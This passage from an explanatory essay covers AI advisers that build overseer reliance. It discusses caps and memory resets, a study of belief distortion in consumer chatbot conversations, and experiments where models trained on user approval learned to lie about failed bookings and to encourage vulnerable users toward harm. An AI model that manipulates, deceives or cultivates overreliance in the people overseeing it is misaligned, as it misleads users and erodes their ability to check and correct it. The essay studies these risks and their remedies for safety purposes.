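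Such a decision can also be irreversible. Suppose the robot tells the overseer every day to scrap the press, and she follows its advice one time in 20. The cap of 0.05 holds throughout, but after 60 days there is only about a 5% chance that the factory still has a press. If the cap leaves enough room, the adviser still has a reason to build reliance below it.

A periodic memory reset limits the length of the relationship instead. If sessions are short enough, the adviser loses more by building reliance than it gains, so it has no incentive to build it. But a reset doesn't limit how much influence an adviser could gain within a session. If each message built reliance ten times as fast as in the example, ε could reach 0.77 by the last of 15 rounds.

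Erasing the robot's memory also may leave the overseer's habit in place. Oberman's result about the incentive assumes that ε returns to 0 at the start of each session, and he notes that a trusting user may start with a higher value. Replacing the overseer would come closer to a real reset, but even a new overseer may have heard that the robot is usually right.

Neither safeguard brings back a press the overseer has scrapped or skills she has lost through lack of practice. Both can also make the agent less useful, since a cap restricts good advice as well as bad, and a reset removes helpful memories. The people who enforce a cap may also rely on an AI's advice about whether to keep it.

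### What the model leaves out

People in the model either obey a message or act as if they had never read it. A real overseer might use the advice to form her own plan. If the robot recommends an unusual route for the crates, for instance, she might guess that something is blocking the normal one and go to clear it. Reliance in the model also grows in the same way whether the advice is good or bad. Oberman chose this to cover the worst case, but people sometimes stop trusting an adviser that keeps making mistakes.

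Measuring reliance with a single number can understate the danger. If an overseer has a 47% chance each day, independent of other days, of following the advice to skip a check, she will check about every two days on average and soon notice the misplaced crates. But her trust may depend on the subject. She might question the robot about its battery but never about the crates, and then she wouldn't discover the mistake.

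The model also holds the person's goals fixed. An adviser might persuade its overseers to change their goals, and they would then have no complaint about the result. Oberman leaves this to future work.

### Deference in real conversations

Some people hand decisions to AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and a larger one rated the rest for signs that the AI might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The larger model used a four-level scale, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

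Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The study also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because users may not notice the harm or return to report it.

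Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also received more positive ratings than average. This roughly fits Oberman's assumption about approval, but it doesn't show that reliance caused the higher ratings. Among rated conversations, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

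The study provides little evidence about professional overseers. It covered consumers and began by filtering out purely technical work, so an engineer who approves an agent's code without reading it might not appear in the figures. It also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't test the central assumption of Oberman's model, that the same person becomes more reliant over time.

An explanation doesn't always make people follow AI advice more closely. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people chose pension investments. Neither using GPT-4o nor adding a GPT rationale detectably changed how closely they followed the recommendation. However, the analysis concerns a single recommendation and doesn't test whether people stop checking an adviser that has been right for months.

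### Manipulation learned from approval

Language models can learn to manipulate people when training rewards them for winning approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through normal safety training, and at first it behaved acceptably in nearly all the tests.

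In one test, a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from making the trip. In another, it acted as a therapist for simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, and it learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so. It did this even when only 2% of users could be influenced this way, picking them out from descriptions of their character and behaving properly with the others. In a company with 50 overseers, 2% would be one person, so average ratings could easily hide the problem.

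The attempted remedies helped only partly. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the data for the booking test, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often this would happen in practice. They do suggest that limiting the length of a relationship isn't enough, because the harmful behaviour appeared in conversations of only one or two turns, well below the 15 rounds in Oberman's example. A reset may remove the reason to build a habit of reliance, but an agent can still gain approval by misleading somebody once.

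### Removing the incentive to influence people

Designers could try to remove the agent's reason to influence its overseers, instead of measuring and penalising the influence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this for what they call delicate state, which is any part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a person's beliefs.

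When the agent considers an action, it calculates its reward as if the delicate state would develop just as it would under some default action. If $a$ is the action, $\bar a$ the default and $Z$ the delicate state, then

$$\text{score of } a = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{total reward if the agent takes } a \text{ but } Z \text{ develops as under } \bar a\big]$$

In the simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as if the person would still be on the path after the push, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

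We can apply the same method to Oberman's adviser by treating reliance as delicate state and the helpful answer as the default. A message that builds reliance still lowers approval by 0.1, but the adviser no longer counts the later benefit. It therefore gives the helpful answer however long the relationship lasts.

This works only because building reliance lowers the adviser's approval in the example. Suppose a flattering message instead earned 0.1 more approval than an honest one. The adviser would send it for the immediate reward, and the overseer would become more reliant as a side effect. Sharma and colleagues found high ratings for potentially harmful conversations, so this worry is not only theoretical.

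Farquhar and colleagues call the missing condition stability, meaning that the delicate state is unlikely to change for the worse when the agent isn't trying to change it. They show what happens without stability in a simulated service that recommends articles. Readers become more interested in whatever topics they see, and an ordinary recommender has an incentive to make their tastes more predictable. Removing this incentive slowed the change in tastes, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But tastes still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

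The method also lets an agent benefit from changes that have already happened. If the person in the first example falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, an agent whose overseer already trusts it too much has no reason to exploit her trust less, or to help her get back into the habit of checking.

The method is also difficult to apply to people. Designers have to decide which parts of a person's mind to protect, observe them at least partly, and predict how they would change under the default. Beyond the effects of a single step, experiments alone can't reveal the quantities the method needs, so designers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. For an overseer, the simulation would have to predict how much she would trust the robot if it had given her different advice for months.
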